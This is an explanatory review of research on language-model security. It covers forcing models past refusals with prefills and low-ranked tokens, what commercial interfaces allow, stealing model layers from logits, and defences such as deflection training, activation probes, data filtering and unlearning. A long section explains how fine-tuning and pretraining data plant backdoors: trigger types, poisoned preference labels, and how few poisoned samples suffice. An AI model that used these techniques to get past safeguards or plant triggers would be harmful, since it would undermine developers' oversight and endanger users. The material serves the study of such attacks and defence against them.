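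The researchers assumed that the model knows the true answer. They excluded cases in which it had learned false information, and report seeing none. An answer can be relevant, complete and clear without being true. Several of the 50 requests are for falsehoods, such as an explanation of why cigarettes don't cause cancer. A persuasive reply to one of these counts as a success, even though it shows only that the model can write persuasively.

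The venue example makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose one model has been told that the party is at the boathouse, while another has been told only to keep the venue secret. When an interrogator forces "The", both models name a venue with a probability of 0.8. The informed model always names the boathouse when it names a venue, while the uninformed one picks at random from 20 venues in town. If the interrogator doesn't know which model they are questioning and considers both equally likely, the chance that a named venue is correct is

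0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1/20) = 0.525

A confident answer tells the interrogator nothing about which model gave it, because both are equally likely to give one.

Repeating the test can help. If the interrogator forces the same opening in a new conversation and gets the same venue again, the odds that the model was informed become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. This assumes that an uninformed model guesses at random. If it names the town hall most of the time because parties are often held there, agreement between answers is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that comparing many forced answers could help to detect invented ones, but they did not test the idea.

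Agreement between different models has the same weakness, because models trained on much the same web text can share mistakes as well as knowledge. In the 2023 version, the researchers noted that several models gave similar answers to the same request, and suggested that the models shared a base of harmful knowledge. The revised version leaves this out.

The scoring step makes made-up answers more likely because it chooses the sentence that best resembles an answer, without checking whether it is true. If a model was never told the venue, a few of 1,000 sentences it generates will probably name a place anyway, and the program will rank those highest. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) describes similar problems in jailbroken replies, some of which contradict known facts or become incoherent. It recommends that safety tests concentrate on replies that are factually correct or give instructions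 someone could act on.

Two small privacy tests in the Purdue study do compare forced answers with the truth. In the first, the researchers gave Llama 2 70B the names and locations of three members of their team, and under interrogation it produced all three correct email addresses. In the second, they gave it personal details such as birth dates and asked for likely passwords, and it got one of three right. The researchers can't tell whether the model had memorised the correct answers or guessed them, and they don't report how many guesses it made at each password.

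A better test starts with a secret that the researchers have planted in the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model learned a secret word, such as "gold", from 300 conversations in which the assistant gave hints but never used the word. Another learned the user's gender from 500 examples of advice that depended on it. The training evidently worked, since the trained models did well on tasks that required the secret, while the original models performed at or near chance.

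A smaller model then tried to guess each secret with the help of various techniques. Prefills were among the most effective in every setting, as was having the model with the secret write the user's next message instead of its own. Both did better than methods that examined that model's activations. The guesser knew what kind of secret to look for, and had only two choices when the secret was a gender. Still, the experiment shows that a forced opening can bring out information that a model has. The experiment did not test LINT's search through low-ranked tokens, because the openings were written in advance.

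When researchers write an opening for the model, they may put part of the answer into it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses prefills on models that withhold facts. Some of its openings are the same for every question, while others are written for a particular one. One of the question-specific openings begins by stating that human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees. Like a leading question, it suggests what kind of answer should follow, and it does so much more than a single forced token such as "The".

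The most direct way to measure accuracy under interrogation would be to use questions with known answers. Nikolić and colleagues did this for jailbreaks on models that had learned to refuse mathematics, and defined the loss as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 72% right under attack, the tax is 20%. Accuracy was calculated only over replies that gave an answer, so remaining refusals did not count as mistakes. The tax was close to zero for a method that fills the prompt with example dialogues, and highest for one that automatically rewrites the request. None of the eight attacks tested forces low-ranked tokens, and the losses varied too much to predict how much interrogation would reduce accuracy.

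The Purdue researchers came close to measuring this. They interrogated a model on 50 harmless questions from HotpotQA, a dataset with known answers, and produced ten replies to each. They report that all 500 replies were reasonable and none was toxic, but they don't report accuracy.

They also suggest a defence that would make forced answers less trustworthy. Developers could obscure harmful knowledge during training, so that a model invents an answer when someone forces it to reply. The interrogator would receive a detailed but false answer and would need another source to discover the mistake.

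## Who can still interrogate a model now that providers limit token scores?

Interrogation requires a ranking of the possible next tokens and a way to force the model to use a chosen one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has both, and the developer can't withdraw that access. Companies that sell access over the internet can decide how much to offer, and the rules have changed considerably since the Purdue researchers interrogated OpenAI's completion models in 2023.

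Those commercial models have been shut down or were scheduled to be. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024 and scheduled GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to shut down on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the main chat version of GPT-3.5. Researchers can still repeat the experiments on Llama 2 and the other open models, because copies of the weights remain in circulation.

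### What the interfaces allow

A program that calls a commercial model sends the conversation along with some settings. One setting may ask for token scores. Another, token bias, lets the caller add a number to a token's logit before softmax:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

A bias of b on a single token multiplies its odds by exp(b). In the secret party venue example, the model had a 0.2% chance of beginning its reply with "The". A bias of 5 would raise that to about 23%, and a bias of 10 to about 98%. The third relevant feature is prefill, which Anthropic's *Create a Message* defines as ending the conversation with an unfinished reply for the model to continue.

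The table shows what the documentation offered on the dates given.

| Feature | Open-weight model on the user's own computer | OpenAI chat interface, 4 October 2026 | Anthropic interface, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores | Whole vocabulary | Up to 20 tokens per position | No setting listed |
| Token bias | Any value | −100 to 100 | No setting listed |
| Prefill | Always possible | None described | Rejected by Claude 4.6 and later models and by Claude Mythos Preview |
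| Reasoning models | Same access | Available settings vary by model | Prefill rule as above; some models always reason |

OpenAI's limit of 20 scores is up from five for its completion models in 2023. The increase probably doesn't help an interrogator much, since useful openings in the Purdue tests often ranked in the hundreds. Token bias is also poorly suited to interrogation, because it applies throughout a reply, while interrogation changes one token and leaves the rest to the model.

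Access is even more limited for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI returned token scores only when the caller had switched reasoning off. Callers can switch it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the older rule still applies, nobody outside OpenAI can get token scores from those last two models.

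In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefill as a "powerful technique" for controlling the format of a reply, although it didn't work with extended reasoning. By November 2026, a request with a prefill to Claude 4.6 or any later model returned an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can also reject temperature and related settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which limits the attack that varies the decoding settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates the ban on prefill, was due to retire on 30 November.

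Other changes restrict what a caller can write on the model's behalf. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, callers can no longer force that model to use a tool, which would have determined how its reply began. They also can't turn off its reasoning, and the interface rejects a request if the caller has edited the model's latest reasoning. Anthropic lists these as changes that may break existing software, not as defences against interrogation, so the protection may be partly a side effect.

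A caller can still write the model's earlier replies in full, because the interface accepts past turns as text. But the model must then begin a new reply, and alignment training has the most effect at the start of a reply. In the experiments on Any-Depth Alignment, the marker that opens a new reply was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4 refuse again.

Many models are available through more than one company, and each interface has its own rules. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service, documented token scores and the same range of token bias in March 2026. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, documented up to 20 scores per position in June, but a gateway can't pass on scores that the company running the model doesn't return. Any company can host an open-weight model and offer as much access to it as it likes.

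### What the scores gave away

Companies had another reason to restrict token scores, because the scores reveal facts about the model itself. A network's last step multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a d of only a few thousand, so its logits can't vary independently. Suppose d is 1, the vocabulary has three tokens, and their rows in W are 2, −1 and 3. Whatever the input, the three logits will be in the proportions 2 : −1 : 3, and someone who saw a few sets of them would notice the pattern. With a larger d the pattern is harder to see, but it still reveals the size of d and, with enough data, much of W.

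Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The copy was exact up to a change of coordinates, which does not affect the output. They also worked out GPT-3.5-turbo's d, which OpenAI had not published, and estimated that recovering the model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the same d at about 4,096. They showed that the pattern can also serve as a fingerprint that lets customers detect unannounced changes to a model.

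The leak exposed one of the model's many layers, but no training data or refused answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Their paper discusses remedies such as preventing callers from using token bias and token scores in the same request, or adding noise to the scores.

Remedies for this leak don't necessarily stop interrogation. The Purdue program uses only the order of the tokens, and a little noise would leave most of that order intact. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li et al., September 2026) claims that an attacker can steer a model's choice of tokens through an interface that returns only text, if it also lets the caller write the start of the reply (prefill). If this is right, hiding the scores makes such an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Refusing prefill would do more,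 because the attack depends on it.

### Training for recovery and deflection

No interface rule can protect an open-weight model, so its developer has to build any defence into the weights. One option is Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which teaches the model to return to refusal partway through a harmful answer. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategic Deflection* that an attacker who can force tokens at every step of the reply can suppress the later refusals in the same way as the first one.

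Recovery training could still make interrogation slower and less reliable. In a hypothetical ten-sentence answer, an ordinary model might return to refusing at two sentences, and a model with recovery training at nine. If the interrogator finds a token that gets past each refusal 95% of the time, the chance of completing the answer is 90% (0.95²) for the ordinary model and 63% (0.95⁹) for the model with recovery training. The training might also make useful tokens rarer, which would reduce the chance further. But an attacker who can fine-tune the model has an easier option, because even a short run of harmless training removed most of the protection from Gemma 2.

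Rachidy and colleagues propose that a model under attack should give an answer that seems cooperative but contains nothing harmful, rather than rely on refusal. For example, if asked for ways to steal from a museum, it should describe how museums protect their collections. Suppressing words such as "sorry" and "cannot" then doesn't help the attacker, because the safe answer doesn't contain them.

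To teach this, Rachidy and colleagues started with 100 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a harmless question on the same subject. They then paired every instruction with 34 agreeable openings, which gave 3,400 training examples. Each example has a safe reply and a harmful one, both starting with the same opening. The main part of the training penalty is

−log σ( β × [log P(safe reply) − log P(harmful reply)] )

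where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β is a constant. The log-probability of a reply is the log-probability of its opening plus that of the rest given the opening. Since both replies have the same opening, its contribution cancels out. This part of the penalty therefore depends entirely on what the model writes after it has begun to agree, which is where ordinary alignment training has little effect.

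Suppose β is 0.1, and the rest of the safe reply has a log-probability of −60 while the rest of the harmful one has −50. The penalty is then about 1.31. If training raises the first value to −50 and lowers the second to −80, the penalty falls to about 0.05.

A second part of the penalty rewards the model for giving the safe reply a high probability, so that its writing stays fluent. The safe reply includes the agreeable opening, so the training may make the model more likely to start agreeing with a harmful request. This is safe only if the model then reliably deflects the request.

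Rachidy and colleagues trained three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on 2,890 of the examples. They tested the models on 520 other harmful requests, using an attack that forces the reply to open agreeably and lowers the logits of refusal words throughout. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was harmful. They report that the training significantly reduced the attack's success rate without making the models worse at ordinary tasks.

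The test was close to the training, though. The attack forced an opening that promised a step-by-step guide, and at least one of the 34 training openings promised almost the same thing. Interrogation would be a harder test, because it compares hundreds of possible sentences and keeps the one that best answers the original question. A deflection would usually score badly, so if even a few candidates answered the question, the program would choose one of them.

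Strategic Deflection is designed to stop attackers who control how the model picks its tokens, so it can work on a model whose weights are public. But it is unlikely to survive fine-tuning. The defence is a light fine-tune that Rachidy and colleagues ran on a single graphics processor, and the model still has the knowledge it has learned not to use. An attacker could presumably undo it with a similar amount of training.

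### Checking the reply during generation

A company that runs the model on its own servers can also check the reply while the model is producing it. Any-Depth Alignment does this using the model's ability to recognise harm, which persists even when the model has stopped refusing. In the simpler version, the software periodically makes a temporary copy of the reply, inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues. The other version uses a linear probe to read the model's activations at the marker, without generating extra text.

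Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with other defences on Gemma 2 9B, using four sets of harmful requests and a prefill of 500 tokens from a harmful answer. The last column covers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Harmful replies refused or flagged, by set of requests | Harmless questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
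| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment with a short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment with a probe | 99.7–100.0% | 0.4% |

The probe did best in both columns. Its 0.4% counts only the questions that the probe itself flags. A product using it would refuse more, since Gemma refuses 14.0% of these questions without any added defence. Llama Guard also looks precise in the last column, but it wrongly flagged 13.2% of the questions in a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 0.3% for the probe.

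Recovery training did not make Gemma refuse more of the harmless questions, as it had with Llama 2.

The probe also uses less time and memory than a separate classifier, which had to read the whole text. For a reply of 10,000 tokens, the classifier took nearly half a second and 938 MB of memory, while the probe took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 MB. A company can therefore check often, but frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a harmless reply 0.1% of the time and the errors are independent, 40 checks would stop about 4% of harmless replies. The measured rates already include repeated checks and are mostly much lower than 4%, so the errors are evidently rarer or tend to affect the same replies.

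The same probe, checking every 25 tokens, also reduced the average success rate of four well-known jailbreaks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. None of those attacks was designed to fool a probe, and attackers who adapt to it may do better, as they did against most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the reply.

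The tests used prefills written in advance. The probe should also work when an interrogator chooses the tokens, because it checks the reply so far, regardless of how each token was chosen. It might do worse on short answers. A password or a party venue takes only a few tokens, so it could be complete before the first check, and it may not look harmful.

The probe still works well when a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the company's servers. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless instructions, it caught more than 99% of harmful replies with a prefill of 100 tokens. Training on harmful answers weakened it somewhat on Gemma but hardly at all on Llama 2. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the probe, and Zhang and colleagues say the method can't protect a model whose users control the software.

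### Removing the knowledge

The defences so far leave the refused answer inside the model. If the model had never learned the answer, forcing it to reply would produce only a guess. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data, or try to erase it afterwards, which researchers call machine unlearning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject but no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats to see how quickly the knowledge would come back. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times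 as much as the other defences tested, which were added after pretraining.

This is the best evidence that a defence can hold against someone who has the weights and can fine-tune them. An attacker can always restore the knowledge by training the model on enough new text about the subject, but they have to supply that text. Fine-tuning away a refusal doesn't require this, because the model already has the knowledge.

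Filtering has other weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an assistant that can search the web might find what its developer had filtered out. The developer also has to decide what to remove before pretraining, so filtering can't repair a model that people have already downloaded. And filtering helps only with requests that depend on specific facts. One of the Purdue requests was for an argument that cigarettes don't cause cancer. A model can write that using only general knowledge and ordinary writing skill, which no developer would want to filter out.

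Unlearning is attractive because it works on an existing model, but it has held up much less well. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by applying unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuning the model on some of them and asking about the others. Learning one fact did not help in guessing another, so the model's answers should have stayed poor if it had lost the remaining facts. Instead, for facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning.

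Apparently the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts. Hidden facts are harder to extract by forcing tokens, because the model may no longer rank the right continuation highly after any opening. So unlearning may help against an attacker who can only interrogate the model, but the evidence suggests it offers little protection against one who can also fine-tune the weights.

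## How does fine-tuning plant a hidden trigger, and how little data does it take?

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to erase. It can also plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. This doesn't require any mistake in the training itself, because the model learns the backdoor the same way it learns everything else in the data.

### Two goals in one training run

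Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, write the attacker's goal as a sum of two penalties. (A different Wei led the work on *Jailbroken*.)

minimise over θ: (1 − α) × average of L(f(x), y) over clean examples + α × average of L(f(x′), y′) over triggered examples

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the model and L for the usual training penalty. A clean example pairs an ordinary input x with a normal reply y. A triggered example pairs x′, an input that contains the trigger, with y′, the output the attacker wants. The number α sets how much the triggered examples count. If the attacker only contributes data, α is the poisoned share of the training set.

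The two goals would conflict if the same input had to produce two different replies. The trigger avoids this conflict because it makes the inputs different. Suppose a developer trains a model on arithmetic questions. In 99% of the examples the reply is a refusal, and in the other 1% the question contains the word "marigold" and the reply gives the answer. Let the model's log-odds of answering be

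a + b × t

where t is 1 if "marigold" is present and 0 if it isn't. A model that ignores the word has b = 0, and the best it can do is answer 1% of all questions. Its penalty is then about 0.01 on the clean examples and 4.6 on the triggered ones, for an average of 0.056. With a = −5 and b = 10, the model answers 0.7% of ordinary questions and 99.3% of triggered ones, and the penalty is about 0.007 on both. Training lowers the average penalty, so it moves the model towards this second solution.

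Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, demonstrated this on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. They took 1,000 coding examples and replaced one-fifth of them with the same question and a reply that contained a random string. When given that question, the best models reproduced strings of up to 100 characters verbatim, and they produced no part of them in reply to other prompts. The poisoned data did not significantly raise the training loss. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so even this small set was enough to learn both behaviours.

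A working backdoor therefore has to do well on two measures, which *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines for classifiers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's label, counting only inputs whose correct label is different. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the attacker's label is "positive", a classifier that calls every film review positive would have an attack success rate of 100%. But its clean accuracy would be only 50% on an even mix of positive and negative reviews, and the developer would reject it.

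If a product handles 100,000 requests a day and the backdoor misfires on 0.1% of them, users see 100 strange responses a day. High clean accuracy prevents this. It also makes ordinary testing unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the test questions probably don't contain the trigger.

### Names, instructions and topics

A trigger can be as simple as a name. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used "James Bond" as a stand-in for any name or phrase an attacker might care about. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an open Google model, with between 770 million and 11 billion weights. The training data covered ten tasks of judging whether a text is positive or negative, such as rating reviews or spotting toxic comments. They put poisoned examples into five of these tasks, then tested the models on 13 tasks not in the training data, using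 negative texts that mentioned James Bond.

With enough poisoned examples, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights labelled nearly all of these texts as positive, averaged over the 13 tasks. Their accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The backdoor spread well beyond the poisoned tasks because instruction tuning teaches a model to apply what it learns, including the false association, to new tasks.

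Wan and colleagues explain which examples have the most influence by considering a very simple classifier, one that adds up a weight for each word in a text. When a training example has the label "positive", it raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

(number of times the trigger appears) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the classifier already gives to "positive". If p is 0.95, each mention counts for 0.05. If p is 0.05, because the text is plainly negative, each mention counts for 0.95, or 19 times as much. Examples with false labels are therefore the strongest, but a person checking the data might notice them. An attacker can use only correctly labelled examples, which are weaker but much harder for a human checker to spot.

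Xu and colleagues changed only the instructions that came with the texts, not the texts or their labels. An instruction might ask whether a film review is positive. The attacker replaces it with a differently worded one on a small share of the examples, all of which have the label the attacker wants. The model learns to give that label whenever it sees the new wording. The table gives the results for FLAN-T5, another family of Google models, averaged over three runs.

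| Task | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy with poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| Emotions in tweets | 84.5% | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Types of question | 97.2% | 97.0% | 99.1% |

The same researchers also tried five older methods that alter the text instead of the instruction. The best averaged a 46% success rate over the four tasks, and one that inserts a rare word averaged only 17%. Xu and colleagues suggest that these methods do worse because instruction-tuned models are influenced more by the instruction than by the rest of the input. A backdoor's success depends heavily on where the trigger is, and a poisoned dataset doesn't guarantee a working backdoor.

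Both kinds of trigger have to appear in the input to be useful, but some topics come up without any help from the attacker. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used a topic as the trigger in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. Whenever the topic came up, they wanted the model to respond as though the user had added an extra instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. To make the poisoned examples, they gave another model questions about the topic together with the extra instruction, then deleted the instruction and kept the biased answers.

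The target model was Alpaca 7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. The clean version gave no negative answers to 200 test questions about Biden. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers were negative, rising to 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 520. Adding more examples had little further effect, partly because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for bias. A stronger OpenAI model that was openly told to be negative gave negative answers only 44.0% of the time.

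The effect depended heavily on the topic. With 520 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's existing tendencies on abortion are harder to override because pretraining data contain so much discussion of it. In another test, they trained the model to add a harmless line to any program it wrote in Python. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers and 3.0% of Java answers.

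The researchers note that this is strictly targeted poisoning and not a backdoor, because the trigger is part of what the user means to ask. The practical difference is that an ordinary user sets it off without knowing, and the attacker never has to contact the model. Answers on the poisoned topic got worse, with GPT-4's quality rating for Biden falling from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, but the researchers found the bias hard to identify by reading the answers without checking other sources.

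### Poisoned preferences

An attacker can also poison preference training. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who helps label which of two replies is better. For the arithmetic-refusing model, such an attacker would mark the refusal as better on most requests, but the answer as better on requests containing "marigold". Rando and Tramèr planted a more general backdoor, with a single secret trigger meant to bring out harmful behaviour on any request.

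This attack has to work twice, first on the reward model and then on the language model that learns from its scores. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the labels corrupted the reward model. The backdoor survived the second stage only when the attacker poisoned a larger share, which Rando and Tramèr call "likely impractical". They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback might be naturally robust to small amounts of poisoned labels, but they did not test the largest models and suggest that others do so.

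One possible reason is that the language model is never trained directly on the poisoned labels. It can learn the backdoor only if the trigger appears during reinforcement learning and the model happens to write the kind of reply that the corrupted reward model scores highly. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the attacker supplies the exact replies that the model is trained to write.

### Style, emotion and earlier replies

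Defenders can search for a trigger that is a rare word or a repeated phrase, so several studies from 2026 use triggers with no fixed wording. Wei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite ordinary requests in one of six styles, including legal, biblical and Shakespearean English. The poisoned model was meant to answer such a request normally and then add a sentence chosen by the attacker.

Style triggers often failed with ordinary training. On Llama 3.1 8B, five of the six styles set off the added sentence only 1.5% to 11% of the time, even though one-fifth of the training data was poisoned. A fixed trigger sentence worked 74.5% of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the length of the replies. If the attacker's sentence takes up 10 of a reply's 200 tokens, it makes up only 5% of the tokens in the penalty, so the model can do well without learning it. When they added terms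 to the penalty that covered only the attacker's sentence, the success rate for Shakespearean English rose from 11% to 94%. But only someone who runs the training can change the penalty, so an attacker who only contributes data is limited to the lower rates.

An emotional tone worked better as a trigger. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, rewrote a small number of Alpaca instructions to sound, for example, angry or excited, and paired them with a fixed reply. On four models of about 7 billion weights, the backdoor worked at least 99.3% of the time. Poisoning barely changed Llama 2 7B's clean accuracy, which was 18.4% without it and 18.0% with it. Both scores are low because an automatic measure counted a reply as correct only if it was very similar to a reference answer.

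To check that the models were responding to emotion, Liu and colleagues rewrote the emotional requests without the emotion. The success rate fell from 93–99% to zero. Surface features explain only part of the effect. Adding capital letters to a neutral request triggered the backdoor 3.4% of the time on average, repeated punctuation 5.8%, emoji 31.0%, and all three together 45.3%.

Real users write in capitals, add emoji and lose their temper, and any of these could set off the backdoor by accident. The clean accuracy comes from calm, neutral requests, so it probably overstates how well the backdoor would stay hidden in a real product.

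A trigger can also come from the model instead of the user. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a word in the model's earlier reply. (They are not the Zhangs behind the Purdue study or *Any-Depth Alignment*.) The attacker first asks an innocent question whose answer is likely to contain a particular uncommon word. If the word appears, the model complies with a harmful request in the next message. The researchers trained four open models on 1,000 conversations each, with 5% to 20% of them poisoned. They also included matching conversations in which the word was absent and the model refused.

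| Model, with 5% of conversations poisoned | The word appeared | Attack succeeded once it had appeared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 93.8% | About 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.5% | 100% | About 51% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 100% | About 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | About 31% |

Zhang and colleagues report the third column as the attack success rate. The last column is the product of the two before it and is closer to the success rate an attacker would get in one conversation, although the attacker could try again.

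At this level of poisoning, the models still refused at least 98% of harmful requests when the earlier conversation was ordinary. But when the attacker asked for the word and it didn't appear, Gemma refused only 82.7%. Gemma may have partly learned to respond to the kind of question that leads to the word, as well as to the word itself.

### From percentages to counts

Most of these studies describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. These percentages vary widely, but the numbers of poisoned examples are more similar.

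| Study | Trigger | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Name | About 2% | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | Instruction | As little as 1% | Dozens |
| Yan and colleagues | Topic | 0.1% | 52 |
| Wei and colleagues | Style | 20% | About 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | Emotion | 1% | 364 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Word in an earlier reply | 5% | 50 |

The shares differ by a factor of 200, while the counts range only from dozens to a few hundred. This comparison is rough, since the backdoors do different things and few of the researchers looked for the smallest number that would work. Still, the count may matter more than the share. If so, a large training set gives less protection than its size suggests.

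In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned samples an attack needs. Most of them worked at AISI, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned samples.

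### 250 documents

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model had about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

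The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would not be detectable at this stage, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them.

They measured success by perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over all tokens)

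Here p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if every probability is 0.004, it is 250. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

The attack succeeded on every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, especially with 500 documents. At that stage, the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

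Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table shows how small a share this becomes as the training data grow. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the share had to match the smallest model's.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
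| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

At the 0.1% assumed in the earlier research, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model.

The marigold example suggests why the extra clean text made so little difference. Clean questions have t = 0, so they never change b, the number that links the trigger to the attacker's output. Only poisoned examples change b, so the same number of them has much the same effect however many clean examples surround them. In a real network, though, the same weights serve many purposes, so clean text can slowly alter what the model learned about the trigger. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of this effect.

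A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, instead of training a model from scratch. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples the model had seen again mostly determined the result.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many of them into each batch, the group of training examples a model processes before it adjusts its weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, and packing the examples into fewer batches means fewer such adjustments. A real attacker's examples would probably be spread thinly across batches, which favours the attack.

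### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request was followed by the trigger and a compliant answer. They used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples to give the model a clear contrast to learn from. When they kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate barely changed.

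They fitted an equation to these results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples for a 50% success rate when n is 1,000, and only about 20 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they rise as the dataset grows.

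GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly, although it needed more poisoned examples to learn to comply with harmful requests. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size to switch to German more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of 1,000 examples but only 0.05% to 0.09% of 100,000.

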